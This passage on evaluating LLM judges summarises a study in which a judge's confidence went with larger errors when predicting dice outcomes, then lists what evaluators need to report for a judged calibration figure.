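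Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested whether a judge's confidence identifies its worst estimates. A judge read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, predicted how often each side would come up, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 90.9 when the description contained no information about the die's bias, and 14.8 when the description gave strong information and the judge's predictions were almost exact. Higher confidence went with larger errors overall, and sending the low-confidence cases to experts did no better than choosing cases at random. The test used one judge and one prompt design, and predicting dice is unlike grading answers. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume that a confident verdict is safe to leave unchecked. They can use the judge's confidence to divide answers into groups, as long as people check a random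 sample from each.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to check a judged calibration figure or compare it with another:

- the prompts, exact model versions, sampling settings and length limits for the answering model and the judge;
- the number of missing confidences, refusals and failed judge calls, the value recorded for each, and the score under other treatments;
- the calibration formula, the grouping method and the number of answers in each group;
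- how the evaluators drew the human-checked sample, how many answers it contains at each confidence level, and whether reviewers saw the reference answer or the judge's verdict;
- the judge's extraction errors, and its sensitivity and specificity by confidence level, with margins of error;
- the score before and after correction, the assumptions behind the correction, and the sources of error that its interval covers;
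- the saved responses, extracted confidences and grades, or the reason for withholding them.
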